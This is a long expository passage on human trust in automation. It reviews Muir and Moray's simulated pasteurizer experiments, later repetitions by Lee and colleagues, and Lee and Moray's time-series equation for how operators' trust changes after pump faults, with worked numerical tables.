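Muir and Moray also recruited engineering graduate students for their second experiment. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes one of the two experiments as qualitative and the other as quantitative. These terms probably refer to the errors being compared, since operators gave numerical ratings in the first experiment. That experiment compared kinds of error, while a quantitative one would compare amounts of error.

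Both the kind and the amount of error affect trust. Lee cites Muir and Moray's work, along with Lee and Moray's, as evidence that the recovery of trust after a fault depends on how large the fault is and whether it varies. Making an error smaller may therefore not be enough to increase trust. If an engineer replaces a steady 10 per cent error with a random 2 per cent one, the pump becomes more accurate, but operators may trust it less.

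Wang and Pinto also take the experiments to show that trust is not simply present or absent but has several levels, possibly continuous ones.

### Errors that cost no milk

*Trust in automation. Part II* reports that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even when the incompetence had no effect on the performance of the whole system. An error can leave overall performance unaffected because the operator makes up for it.

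Suppose raw milk enters the plant at 20 litres a second, the main vat holds 500 litres, and the pump delivers 10 per cent more than the operator requests. In manual mode, the operator types in 20. The pump delivers 22, and after ten seconds the vat is down to 480 litres. The operator notices the drop and works out that the pump is delivering a tenth too much. To refill the vat, the operator types in 17.3, which makes the pump deliver about 19. After 20 seconds the vat is back at 500 litres. From then on the operator types in 18.2, because 18.2 plus 10 per cent is about 20.

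The plant now runs exactly as it would with a perfect pump. The same amount of milk reaches the heater, and with the same steam it comes out at the same temperature. The error hasn't affected the plant's output, apart from any milk that came out too cool in the first few seconds. But the operator now knows that the pump doesn't run at the rate it is set to, and that the plant is running well only because someone is correcting for the error.

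It is reasonable to trust such a pump less. Correcting for its error takes attention that the operator could give to the heater, and the operator has to repeat the correction whenever the flow changes. A 10 per cent error today is also some reason to expect a worse fault tomorrow, though a much weaker reason if the error has been stable for many years.

The correction also works only in manual mode. In automatic mode, the controller sets the pump to 20 litres a second to match the inflow of milk. The pump delivers 22, so the vat runs dry in 250 seconds if the controller only matches the inflow. An operator is therefore right to distrust this pump's automatic mode, even if the plant has lost no milk under manual control. This probably explains why constant control errors did reduce output in Lee's first repetition, where operators left the pump in automatic mode most of the time. They averaged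 90.8 per cent with a constant control error and 95.1 per cent with a variable one. The original operators worked mostly by hand and averaged 97.3 per cent over all nine plants.

Display errors are harmless only if the operator does not act on them. If the pump delivers exactly the target rate but the display adds 10 per cent, an operator who sets a target of 20 litres a second sees 22. If the operator believes the display and reduces the target to 18.2, the display shows 20 but the pump delivers only 18.2, and the vat gains almost two litres a second. In this case, an operator who distrusts the display and watches the vat instead protects the output.

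Wang and Pinto describe the harmless errors as temporary and of no consequence for the long-term operation of the system. In the first experiment, however, a pump with a constant error had it throughout the four runs. This error was harmless because the operator could correct for it.

The wording of the questions may account for part of the result. In one, operators rated how far they trusted the pump to respond accurately. A pump that is 10 per cent off does not respond accurately, so a lower rating is correct regardless of how the operator feels about relying on it. The question about overall trust is more general, but operators answered it alongside the questions about accuracy and may have applied the same standard.

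The lower ratings are too low as a judgement of how much milk the plant will finish, but they may be about right as a judgement of the pump. Muir's advice to tell users about a machine's limits might have helped, because an operator who knows from the start that a pump runs 10 per cent high has less reason to see each reading as new evidence that the pump is incompetent.

### How far distrust spread

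Muir and Moray also wanted to know whether distrust of one part of a plant spreads to other parts. It might spread only to parts that share equipment, do a related job or affect each other, or it might spread through the whole system. This matters to designers because, at worst, one faulty gauge could lead operators to abandon an otherwise sound plant.

*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* reports that when a pump's display performed poorly, operators also trusted the pump's control less, although the control was working well. According to the review, such unwarranted distrust can lead operators to monitor equipment unnecessarily and override good decisions. In Lee's second repetition, with engineering students, trust in the pump's control averaged 81 when the display was accurate and 69 when it had a variable error.

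The loss of trust in the pump did not spread to the three-way valve, the plant's other automatic component. Lee writes that Muir and Moray found no significant effect on it. This is notable because the pump affects what the valve does. When the pump delivers too much, it sends cooler milk through the heater, and the valve sends more of it back. Operators could have blamed the valve for this but apparently did not. However, an experiment with six people can easily miss a small effect, so the result is stronger evidence against a large loss of trust in the valve than against a slight one.

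Distrust also did not spread to other, similar systems. Operators judged each system on its own properties. If they had carried their distrust from one plant to the next, they would have rated a good pump lower whenever it came after a bad one.

Operators may have distrusted a working control because they could not tell which part of the pump was at fault. An operator who sets the pump to 20 litres a second and sees 22 on the display does not know at first whether the control or the display is wrong. It makes sense to trust both a little less until the vat level shows which one it is. Distrust that seems to spread from the display to the control may therefore be ordinary uncertainty about the cause.

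This explanation fits Lee's first repetition well. Nine of the twelve operators reported noticing errors but could not describe how control errors differed from display errors. The explanation fits the original experiment less well, because Muir and Moray wrote that their operators could detect the errors and discrepancies. Lee suggests that larger numbers on the screen may have helped them. The picture of the original plant shows a pump flow of 80 litres a second, whereas Lee used 20, so a 10 per cent error would be 8 litres a second rather than 2.

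The two explanations imply different remedies. If operators can't locate the fault, a second flow meter would help by showing them that the control is sound. If they know that only the display is faulty and distrust the control anyway, they would learn nothing new from the meter. Repairing the display quickly, or making it look like a separate piece of equipment, would then be better.

### Trust and the use of automatic mode

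Muir's prediction about the use of automatic mode held up. *Trust in automation. Part II* reports a high positive correlation between trust and use, and operators who distrusted the automation preferred to control the pump by hand.

Yet they used automatic mode very little, and Lee gives the original average as 11.67 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that most of the pumps were faulty, as only one of the nine plants had both exact control and an accurate display. An operator who used automatic mode all the time in that plant and never in the other eight would have used it 11.1 per cent of the time overall, close to the actual figure. But an operator who disliked automatic mode and used it for about a ninth of the time in every plant would have produced the same average. The average fits both cases, but the correlation suggests that the first is nearer the truth.

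If operators did avoid automatic mode in nearly all the faulty plants, they avoided it in some where it would have worked well. In two of the nine plants, the control was exact and only the display was wrong. The automatic controller matches the target to the incoming milk, so it could have kept the vat level steady in those plants whatever the display showed. Rejecting it there would be a practical drawback of distrust spreading from display to control, though a small one for these operators, whose training had made them good at controlling the pump by hand. Their average score of 97.3 left little room for the automation to improve their performance.

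The correlation does not establish that trust caused the operators' choices. Muir and Moray decided how good each pump was, so they could show that a worse pump lowered both trust and use, but it could have lowered each separately. For example, an operator who wants a high score has to switch to manual mode to correct a constant control error. An operator who thought only about the vat level and the score, and had no attitude to the pump, would do the same.

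Use can also affect trust, because operators who take over from the automation see little of what it can do. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to change people's trust without changing the pump. One could give two groups the same pump and tell one group that it had failed in another dairy. If that group trusted the pump less and also used automatic mode less, the pump's actual behaviour could not explain the difference.

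Repeated ratings by the same person are also not independent observations. Six operators with four runs on each of nine plants would produce 216 sets of ratings if they answered after every run, but all of them would come from the same six people. One operator may like machines, give the pump high ratings and leave it in automatic mode every time, while another may dislike machines, give it low ratings and always run it manually. Together they would produce a strong correlation between trust and use of automatic mode, even if neither ever changed modes because of a change in trust.

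Something like this happened in Lee's first repetition, where three operators used only manual mode and three used only automatic mode. The correlation between trust and use was 0.31, so differences in trust were associated with about a tenth of the variation in use. In the second repetition, the correlation was 0.09, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

Muir and Moray concluded that ratings of trust, together with the properties of the automation that determine them, could help to predict and optimise how people and machines divide the work. Prediction is easier than optimisation because it doesn't require knowing the cause. If low ratings reliably go with manual control, a designer can use them as a warning sign. But raising operators' trust in a pump will change how they use it only if trust is one of the causes of use.

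### Trust and monitoring

The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found the same in the last of four experiments on a similar simulated plant, where operators more often checked automation they distrusted. He also calculated how likely operators were to go from one piece of information to each of the others, and found that certain sequences were associated with poor performance. How well an operator supervises a plant may therefore depend on the order of checks as well as the number.

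Checking a reliable pump less often can be sensible, as Moray's work on complacency implies, especially when the operator also has a heater to run. How much less often depends on how quickly a fault does damage. Suppose a good pump in automatic mode suddenly starts delivering 22 litres a second instead of 20. An operator who checks the vat every ten seconds will find at most 20 litres missing. One who checks every 100 seconds may find 200 litres missing, and one who looks away for more than four minutes may find the vat empty. The operator's trust could be reasonable in all three cases, since the pump had worked well until then.

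Operators who monitor the pump less also miss some of the evidence that should lower their trust in it. If the pump delivers too much for half a minute and then recovers, an operator who was busy with the heater may never find out. Trust can then keep growing even though the pump has occasional faults. A distrustful operator is more likely to catch the same fault, which gives them another reason for distrust.

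*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* points out that even the best possible pattern of checks can't catch every fault. Training can at most teach operators that pattern, so it cannot guarantee safety. The review therefore recommends careful attention to alarms and warnings in complex systems. An alarm must be more reliable than the equipment it monitors and must seldom go off without cause, or operators will stop trusting the alarm too.

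## What trust rests on at first: the 1996 result and its repetitions

Muir expected trust in a machine to rest first on predictability, then dependability and finally faith. In their milk plant experiment, she and Moray found the opposite order. Jieun Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment about thirty years later and found neither order. In their results, dependability, the belief that the pump can be counted on, was most closely related to trust at nearly every stage.

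Both teams used stepwise regression. A regression finds the weights that turn the operators' ratings of predictability, dependability and faith into the best estimate of their overall trust:

*trust* = *a* + *b*₁ × *predictability* + *b*₂ × *dependability* + *b*₃ × *faith*

The usual measure of fit is *R*², the share of the variation in trust that the equation accounts for. It is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if the other ratings are no help. The stepwise method builds the equation one rating at a time:

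1. Try each rating alone and keep the one that fits best.
2. Try adding each of the others, and keep one only if it improves the fit by more than chance would.
3. Stop when no remaining rating does so.

The rating that enters first is called the "best predictor", but it may predict trust only slightly better than another rating. Suppose dependability alone accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in trust and predictability alone for 83 per cent. If the correlation between these two ratings is 0.95, adding predictability raises the total only to 90.1 per cent, and the method leaves it out. Yet predictability alone predicts trust almost as well as dependability does, and it could have entered first if a few marks had been different.

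The method also compares operators with one another at a single moment, so an expectation can be essential to trust and still predict it badly. If every operator rates the pump's predictability at 90, that rating cannot explain why some trust the pump more than others. Yet each of them might immediately stop trusting it if it became erratic.

### Faith first

Lee reports that Muir and Moray looked at three points in the operators' experience: the first training session, the last training session and the last run on the plant with the faultless pump. Faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability and finally predictability. Competence predicted trust better than responsibility did, as Muir had expected, in every plant except the one that combined a constant control error with a variable display error.

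According to Lee, predictability was only weakly related to trust after the first training session, but further experience weakened faith and made predictability the deciding factor. This makes sense for someone new to a machine. A couple can get to know each other for months before either has to rely on the other, whereas an operator may have to decide on the first day whether to switch the pump to automatic. After only a few deliveries, the operator has little basis for calling the pump predictable, but can still have a general expectation that it will work.

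Muir's own description of faith also helps explain the 1996 result. Lee writes that she thought faith came from predictability, dependability, and the operator's view of whether the machine's software is appropriate and flexible. An engineering student could form that view from the explanation given in training, before seeing much of what the pump did.

These reasons may explain a result that arose by chance. The experiment had only six operators, and the three ratings had much in common. If each rating were equally likely to come first at each of the three points, a different rating would come first each time in two cases out of nine. The exact order that Muir and Moray found would occur by chance once in 27 times, which is unusual, but nobody had predicted that order.

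### Two repetitions on a rebuilt plant

An early announcement of the project, *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, noted that designers now have to consider general users who lack full knowledge of the systems they use. Lee reprogrammed the plant, translated the 1996 questionnaire into Japanese and expected trust to rest mainly on faith at first. A calculation beforehand showed that testing ten operators would give a more than 80 per cent chance of detecting this early link between faith and trust.

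Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba took part, seven of them from engineering. Three let the main vat run empty, and Lee left out their data, leaving nine students, one fewer than the calculation required. The students trained for 8 to 17 sessions, so they were no longer untrained when they ran each of the nine plants four times.

For the second repetition, Lee recruited twelve engineering undergraduates, six women and six men, to match the original operators' background more closely. They trained for 4.5 sessions on average and ran each plant only once. Two of them also let the vat run empty, which left ten. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported two experiments on the rebuilt plant, the second with engineering majors. Lee's chapter on the engineering students draws partly on that work.

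The table gives Lee's Bayes factors for the three expectations. A Bayes factor of 10 means the ratings are ten times as probable if the expectation predicts trust as they are if it does not. A factor of 1 means they are equally probable either way.

| Point in the operators' experience | First repetition: predictability | First: dependability | First: faith | Second repetition: predictability | Second: dependability | Second: faith |
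|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first using automatic mode | 1.8 | 182 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 64.8 | 4.9 |
| First training session | 18.5 | 32.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 65.2 | 2.1 |
| Last training session | 1.2 | 13.7 | 0.6 | 44.6 | 8.3 | 50.1 |
| Faultless pump in the experiment | 8.0 | 169 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 273 | 1.4 |

Dependability accounted for more of the variation in trust than faith or predictability did at seven of the eight points. The same people supplied the ratings at all four points of each repetition, so the eight results are not independent. But the lead was often large. After the men in the first repetition had used automatic mode for the first time, dependability, faith and predictability, taken separately, accounted for 90, 45 and 42 per cent of the variation in their trust.

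Operators with more faith in the pump still tended to trust it more early on, but this time faith was not the best predictor of trust. After the first training session, it accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in trust, while dependability accounted for 92 per cent.

The exception came at the end of the engineering students' training, when faith was the best predictor of trust, closely followed by predictability. Long and colleagues likewise describe dependability as the best predictor at first, with predictability and faith building up later. A late role for faith is closer to Muir's prediction than to her findings with Moray.

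Lee looked for a reason in the engineering students' reports of when they had understood the machinery. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at the point when they felt they understood the pump, but faith was the best predictor when they felt they understood the heater. Lee suggests that a feeling of understanding, gained from experience, may produce faith. If so, the effect did not last, because dependability was again the best predictor by a wide margin when the students later ran the faultless pump.

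### Competence against responsibility

Responsibility usually predicted trust better than competence did in both repetitions. In the first repetition, responsibility accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in trust across all nine plants, and competence accounted for 62 per cent. Responsibility was the best predictor in eight of the plants. In the second repetition, responsibility was the best predictor in seven plants and competence in one, and the result for the remaining plant was not statistically significant.

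Lee attributes the change to how the operators used the pump. Competence concerned the requested flow, and responsibility concerned the volume of milk in the system. An operator who types in 20 litres a second and gets 22 has direct evidence about competence. In automatic mode, the operator requests nothing and mainly sees whether the vat stays at 500 litres. A steady vat is weaker evidence about the pump in manual mode, because it is partly the operator's own doing.

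The first repetition supports this explanation. Competence was the better predictor for operators who used only manual mode, and responsibility for those who used only automatic mode. Competence was also the best predictor for Muir and Moray's operators, as expected, since they worked mostly by hand.

The engineering students fit this explanation less well. They also worked mostly by hand, but responsibility still had the strongest correlation with their trust. Interviews with eleven of them suggest that their priorities also had an influence. Seven thought a high score was the most important reason to trust the pump, and for all seven, responsibility correlated most strongly with trust. The other four cared most about understanding the mechanism. For two of them the strongest correlation was with responsibility, and for the other two it was with competence. Operators who want to produce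 finished milk seem to judge the pump by what it does for the plant.

The plant with a constant control error and a variable display error was an exception in all three experiments. Responsibility led there in 1996, but competence led in both repetitions. Lee found too little evidence to explain this. In the first repetition, competence led by only 58 per cent to 56, which could easily be chance.

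It is also doubtful that operators clearly distinguished competence from responsibility. In the first repetition, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.79 across all the plants and ranged from 0.64 to 0.97 in individual plants. Muir and Moray had also found the two closely related and concluded that both contribute to trust. Lee also cites a 2008 study by Merritt and Ilgen in which the two had about the same relationship with trust. Which of them is more closely related to trust may therefore matter less than the change in results suggests.

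### Which errors lowered trust

In 1996, control errors and display errors both lowered overall trust, but in the repetitions only display errors had a statistically significant effect. In the first repetition, trust averaged 83 with an accurate display and 75 with a variable display error. In the second, Lee's figures for the separate plants give almost the same averages, 84 and 75, although the thesis also reports a smaller difference, 88 against 84. The evidence from the second repetition was weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.3.

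Control errors had no significant effect on overall trust, but average trust was lowest when the error was constant. In the first repetition, average trust was 80 with exact control, 80 with a variable error and 76 with a constant error. In the second, the averages were 81, 81 and 76. Operators in the original experiment had trusted pumps with a variable control error least.

The sizes of the errors probably explain this. Lee's constant error was five times as large as the typical variable one. The engineering students scored 84 per cent with the constant control error, 89 with the variable one and 90 with exact control, so their trust fell roughly in line with their scores. Lee's variable error may have been too small for operators to mind. The repetitions are therefore a poor test of the 1996 finding that unpredictable errors are especially harmful to trust.

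In 1996, trust did not grow when the control error was variable. In the first repetition it rose over the four runs, from 76.9 to 80.4 with a variable error and from 77.5 to 81.7 with exact control. The conventional test found a difference between the kinds of control in how trust changed, but the Bayes factor for this small difference was 0.01, which is strong evidence against it.

Operators who did better at the task trusted the pump more in both repetitions, though the correlation between score and trust was only 0.18 in the first and 0.36 in the second. Muir and Moray had also found a small correlation. Some of what operators reported as trust in the pump may be satisfaction with how the run went.

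### Has familiarity with automation changed trust?

Lee's preferred explanation for the new order is that people have changed. Muir's operators ran the plant in the 1980s, when the people who worked with automation were mostly specialists, while the students of 2018 had grown up with it. The students may have started by assuming that an automatic pump can be counted on, and how much each of them trusted it may then have depended on differences in this belief.

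The main evidence for such a change is how much operators used the automatic pump. They left it in automatic mode 11.67 per cent of the time in the original experiment, about 64 per cent in the first repetition and about 27 per cent in the second. Eight of the twelve men in the first repetition chose automatic mode from the start of training to the end of the experiment. Several said in interviews that they found the task hard and expected the automatic controller to score better.

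Almost none of the participants used automatic mode for close to the average share of the time. In the first repetition, three of the nine men used only manual mode and three used only automatic mode, so the other three must have used automatic mode about 92 per cent of the time for the average to be 64. The engineering students split in a similar way. On the faultless pump, their average was 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 48.3, which is possible only if three of the ten used automatic mode for the whole run and seven never used it.

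If one man had used manual control throughout instead of automatic, the first repetition's average would have been 11 points lower. Lee's statistical test greatly overstates how certain the difference from 1996 is. It appears to compare nine plant averages from each experiment, since its 16 degrees of freedom fit that comparison but not one between nine operators and six. The averages hardly varied from plant to plant, so the test gave a very large result (*t* = 50). But the plants were the same in both experiments, and the uncertainty comes from which people happened to take part.

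Historical change also does not explain the difference between the two repetitions. Lee carried them out at the same university within about two years of each other, yet the use of automatic mode differed by 37 percentage points. The engineering students differed from the operators of the 1980s by only 15 points. An engineering background may explain some of the difference between the repetitions, as Lee had expected, but the two groups also had different amounts of training and ran each plant a different number of times.

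Dependability led in both repetitions despite this difference, so frequent use of automatic mode is unlikely to explain its lead.

### Culture, incentives and unnoticed errors

The original operators were in Canada and Lee's were in Japan. Lee cites Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), who found that trust among Japanese people depends on networks of committed relationships and is lower than among Americans, but their research is about trust in other people. The men in the first repetition rated their trust in the pump at 79 out of 100 on average, which does not look like a general reluctance to trust. Lower trust alone would also not change which expectation predicts it.

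Incentives may matter more. Unlike the original operators, Lee's could not earn a bonus and knew that their performance affected only the score on the screen. Lee suggests that the leading expectation depends on how much risk people perceive. An operator with little at stake may be content to know that the pump generally works, and have no reason to study how it behaves from moment to moment. Lee also thought that the 80 per cent training target had made the engineering students less attentive to errors, because they could reach it without understanding what was wrong.

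Many of Lee's operators could not identify the control errors, which could well have weakened the errors' effects on trust. But this is a poor explanation for why dependability led, because dependability also led on the pump that had no faults.

### Questions that mean nearly the same thing

A simpler explanation is the wording of the questionnaire. Most people would take the dependability question, which asked how far they could count on the pump to do its job, to mean the same as the question about how far they trusted it. Rempel and colleagues had said that dependability probably comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by trust.

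If the two questions mean nearly the same thing, answers to one would naturally predict answers to the other, and the result shows little about how trust develops. This objection applies less easily to the original experiment, which used the same questions in English and found that dependability was the best predictor only in the middle of the experiment. But the Japanese translation may have brought the questions closer in meaning, and six operators may have been too few to reveal the overlap.

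Lee tested for overlap with the variance inflation factor. For each rating, this is

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is now the share of that rating's variation that the other predictors account for. A VIF of 10, Lee's threshold for a problem, means that the others account for 90 per cent of it. In the first repetition, predictability and dependability exceeded this limit after the first training session and again on the faultless pump. When Lee left dependability out at these two points, predictability and faith together accounted for 84 and 76 per cent of the variation in trust. They could do much of dependability's work.

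None of the ratings in the second repetition's analysis of growth exceeded the limit for overlap with the other predictors. The more serious problem, which this test cannot detect, is that one of the predictors means the same as trust itself.

Operators may also have had different things in mind when they gave their ratings. Lee's experimenters expected some engineering students to take "the pump system" to mean the automatic controller or even the whole pasteurizer, and told them to judge only the pump. Lee concluded that future studies need new questions to measure the three expectations.

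Some members of the team later examined trust scales with factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found two separate constructs. If people's answers reflect only two underlying attitudes, a ranking of three expectations is likely to be unstable.

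### What the failed repetitions leave standing

An online atlas of replications lists one repetition of *Trust in automation. Part II*, by Lee and colleagues (2021), and records its outcome as "failed". That label is accurate for the claim that trust begins with faith, but less accurate for the rest of the paper, whose experiments tested many claims. For example, variable display errors lowered trust in 1996 and in both repetitions.

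The repetitions also do not prove that faith came first in the 1980s only by chance. An observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.98 with six operators, and from 0.29 to 0.96 with nine. Ranking three such correlations reliably takes far more people than any of these experiments had. The evidence for dependability is somewhat better because dependability came first in two separate groups, but both groups used the same rebuilt plant and the same translated questions.

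The order Muir predicted has the least support. Predictability was not the best predictor of trust at the start in the original experiment or in any of the repetitions. This is a reason to doubt that trust in a machine grows the way Rempel and colleagues thought it grows in a couple. The results are still consistent with her wider idea that people's trust in a machine is related to several expectations about it, since all of these ratings tended to rise with trust.

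Long and colleagues advise designers to build information about dependability into their systems, because it may control new users' trust. The regressions give this advice only limited support, because they show that people who think they can count on a pump also trust it, but not why they think so. A designer would need to know whether a record of past deliveries, an explanation of the controller or a week of practice changes that belief most.

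An experiment could test Muir's order without asking operators about predictability. Two pumps could waste the same amount of milk, one through a regular error and the other through an irregular one, and beginners and experienced operators could rate their trust in each. The irregular pump should lose more trust among beginners if predictability matters most at first, as Muir proposed, and more among experienced operators if the 1996 order is right.

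## Lee and Moray's equation for how trust changes over time

In their 1992 paper, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how far a person's trust falls when a pump fails and how long it takes to return, which the regressions on faith, dependability and predictability do not show. They had operators rate their trust after every few minutes of work. From the ratings they derived an equation that calculates present trust from the previous rating and recent events in the plant.

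### Sixty trials and two faults

Lee and Moray also used a simulated pasteurizer. Their operators could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual, whereas Muir's could automate only the pump. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* by Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), Lee and Moray's operators completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. Each trial took six minutes, for a total of six hours.

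One of the pumps stopped responding accurately on trial 26, and a pump fault appeared again on trial 40. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, report that a pump failed for one trial on one day and for all trials on another. The one-trial fault was transient and the other was chronic.

The faults were large. Raeth and Reising, who later adapted the equation for fighter pilots, list sizes of 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (1998). Moray told them that these figures were averages, because each fault was a constant plus a random variation around the requested value. A pump with a 30 per cent fault might therefore deliver about 26 litres a second when the operator asked for 20, and the flow would keep changing. In Muir's terms, such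 a pump had both a constant and a variable control error.

After each trial, operators answered questions such as "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely). They also rated the system's predictability, its dependability and their faith in it. According to the instructions, they would "assess the plant's performance based on four criteria", one of which was trust. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this wording led operators to base their trust on the plant's performance and disregard outside circumstances. If so, the instructions partly explain the weight of performance in the equation.

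Lee and See report that the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the ratings of performance than in those of process or purpose. The presence of a fault most affected the rating of process, which makes sense because a pump that does not run at its setting gives reason to doubt how it works, even when output is good.

### The fall and the recovery

Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40. John Lee, whose thesis includes this experiment, found that the effects of both the transient and the chronic fault spread over several trials. Trust recovered gradually after the transient fault.

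Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that trust under the chronic fault reached its lowest point only after six trials, or a little over half an hour. It then rose slowly, although the pump was still faulty. Small faults had little effect on trust, while large ones lowered it and slowed its recovery.

Lee and See attribute the rise in trust during a continuing fault to learning. Trust declines until operators understand the fault and find a way to accommodate it. As in Muir and Moray's plant, operators could correct for the constant part of a fault but not the random part. Trust also failed to recover fully when the pump worked properly again. Lee and See suggest this was partly because operators had switched to manual control and could no longer watch the automatic controller. They contrast this controller with automation that only supplies information,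 such as a system that marks possible targets on a display. A person can ignore that system's advice and still see whether it was right.

Other experiments found a similar pattern. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describes one by Lewandowsky and colleagues, in which participants ran a simulated process and could hand parts of it to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. Faults abruptly reduced trust in the automation, and later fault-free trials restored it. Trust in the supposed human partner also dropped quickly when performance declined. Lewandowsky and colleagues thought a sudden drop in trust was reasonable in an industrial plant, and possibly essential when someone has to act at once.

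Most of the loss of trust can come on the first faulty trial, while a smaller part builds up or fades over the next several trials. Lee and Moray wanted an equation that would describe both parts.

### From a regression to an equation with memory

Lee and Moray began with a regression to identify what made trust change. The plant's performance and the faults both mattered. A regression with these two causes has the form

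*T*(*t*) = *c* + *A*₁ × *P*(*t*) + *A*₂ × *F*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

where *T* is trust on trial *t*, *P* is performance, *F* is the size of the fault, *c* is a constant and *e* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. It needs both causes because a fault can lower trust without reducing output, as Muir and Moray had found.

This regression does not account for what happened on earlier trials. Suppose the pump fails on trial 26 but works on trials 25 and 27, and the plant performs equally well on those two trials. The regression then gives the same trust for both, but operators were still wary on trial 27. It would overestimate their trust on that trial and probably on the next few, so its errors would form runs after each fault. This would violate the standard regression assumption that errors on successive trials are independent.

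Lee and Moray therefore turned to time-series analysis, which treats the order of the observations as information. Their model belongs to a family called ARMAV, for autoregressive moving average vector. "Autoregressive" means that the model uses earlier values of a series to predict its next value, and "vector" means that it handles several series together, here trust, performance and faults. With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising give and the random term that Dekarske and colleagues include, the equation is

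*T*(*t*) = 0.570 *T*(*t*−1) + 0.062 *P*(*t*) − 0.013 *P*(*t*−1) − 0.740 *F*(*t*) + 0.296 *F*(*t*−1) + *a*(*t*)

The published version writes 0.013 as 0.062 × 0.210 and 0.296 as 0.740 × 0.400. The symbols mean:

- *T*(*t*) is trust on the present trial, from 1 to 10, and *T*(*t*−1) is trust on the trial before.
- *P*(*t*) is the performance of the operator and the automation together, as a percentage of the best possible.
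- *F*(*t*) is a code for the size of the fault: 1 for 15 per cent, 2 for 20, 3 for 30 and 4 for 35. A sound pump has the code 0.
- *a*(*t*) is a random disturbance, which stands for everything else that affects the rating.

The first term carries over 57 per cent of the trust from the previous trial. Each extra point of performance adds 0.062 to trust, and each step in the fault code subtracts 0.740. The smallest fault therefore lowers trust as much as losing about 12 points of performance would, even if it does not reduce output.

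The two remaining terms are corrections, so their signs may be the reverse of what a reader expects, with a fault on the previous trial adding to present trust. That fault has already lowered trust on the trial where it occurred, and 57 per cent of the loss carries over to the next trial. The loss carried over is 0.42 for each step in the code, and the correction restores 0.30 of it. The fault therefore still lowers trust on the next trial, but only by about 0.13 per step.

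Lee and Moray had a statistical reason for going back only one trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that their software added earlier trials one at a time and showed whether each improved the fit, and that trials before the last one did not. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* concludes from the model that operators bring a certain level of trust to each session, and that only the one or two latest experiences then affect it.

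That is a little too strong, because the previous trust contains a trace of all earlier events. The trace shrinks to 57 per cent of its size with every trial, so about 6 per cent is left after five trials. Lee and See point out that such a pattern follows an exponential curve, the solution of a first-order differential equation:

d*T*/d*t* = (*T*\* − *T*) / *τ*

Here *T*\* is the level at which trust would settle if conditions stayed the same, and *τ* is the time constant. Trust changes faster the further it is from that level. A factor of 0.570 per trial corresponds to a time constant of about 1.8 trials, or 11 minutes. Lee and See treat the time constant as a measure of temporal specificity, since a short one means that trust closely follows changes in the machine.

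The fit most often quoted for this research, 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance, is for a different equation. John Lee fitted this equation in his second experiment, using operators' trust and their confidence in their own ability to predict how much they used the three automatic controllers.

### One fault, trial by trial

The table applies the published coefficients to eight trials, leaving out the random term. The performance figures are invented. Performance is 70 on every trial except the third, when the only fault, one of 30 per cent (code 3), lowers it to 60.

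| Trial | Performance | Fault code | Carried over from previous trust | From performance, present and previous | From faults, present and previous | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 4.54 | 3.43 | 0 | 7.97 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 4.54 | 3.43 | 0 | 7.97 |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 4.54 | 2.81 | −2.22 | 5.13 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 | 2.93 | 3.56 | +0.89 | 7.37 |
| 5 | 70 | 0 | 4.20 | 3.43 | 0 | 7.63 |
| 6 | 70 | 0 | 4.35 | 3.43 | 0 | 7.78 |
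| 7 | 70 | 0 | 4.43 | 3.43 | 0 | 7.86 |
| 8 | 70 | 0 | 4.48 | 3.43 | 0 | 7.91 |

Trust falls by 2.84 points on the third trial, 2.22 from the fault and 0.62 from the lost output. It recovers nearly four fifths of the loss after one good trial, and the remaining gap shrinks by 43 per cent per trial. If performance took longer to return to 70, trust would also recover more slowly.

If the fault persists and performance remains at 60, trust from the third trial onwards is 5.13, 4.53, 4.19, 4.00, 3.88 and 3.82, approaching 3.74. By the sixth faulty trial, 98 per cent of the fall has occurred. This agrees well with the ratings, which were lowest after six trials.

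The equation produces the later rise in trust only if performance improves. If the operators in this example learn to work around the fault and bring performance back to 70, trust partly recovers, rising from 3.74 towards 4.9 and levelling off there for as long as the pump is faulty. According to the equation, an operator who came to understand the fault perfectly but produced no more milk would have no more trust than before.

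### Where the equation breaks

The equation is linear, so each step in the fault code lowers trust by the same amount, even though the steps cover unequal changes in fault size. Going from no fault to 15 per cent counts as one step, and so does going from 15 to 20 per cent. A 30 per cent fault therefore lowers trust three times as much as a 15 per cent fault, though it is only twice as large. The four codes are enough to describe the faults in this experiment, but they give little basis for predicting the effect of a 5 or 60 per cent fault.

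Evidence from other settings suggests that the relation between trust and a system's performance has thresholds, which a linear equation like Lee and Moray's cannot produce. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describes a 1997 study by Moffa and Stokes in which medical staff came to doubt a decision-support system only when its errors were large. Moffa and Stokes thought that the staff deferred to the system as an expert. Lee and See cite some evidence that trust declines quite rapidly once reliability drops below a certain level, but estimates of that level range from 60 to 90 per cent.

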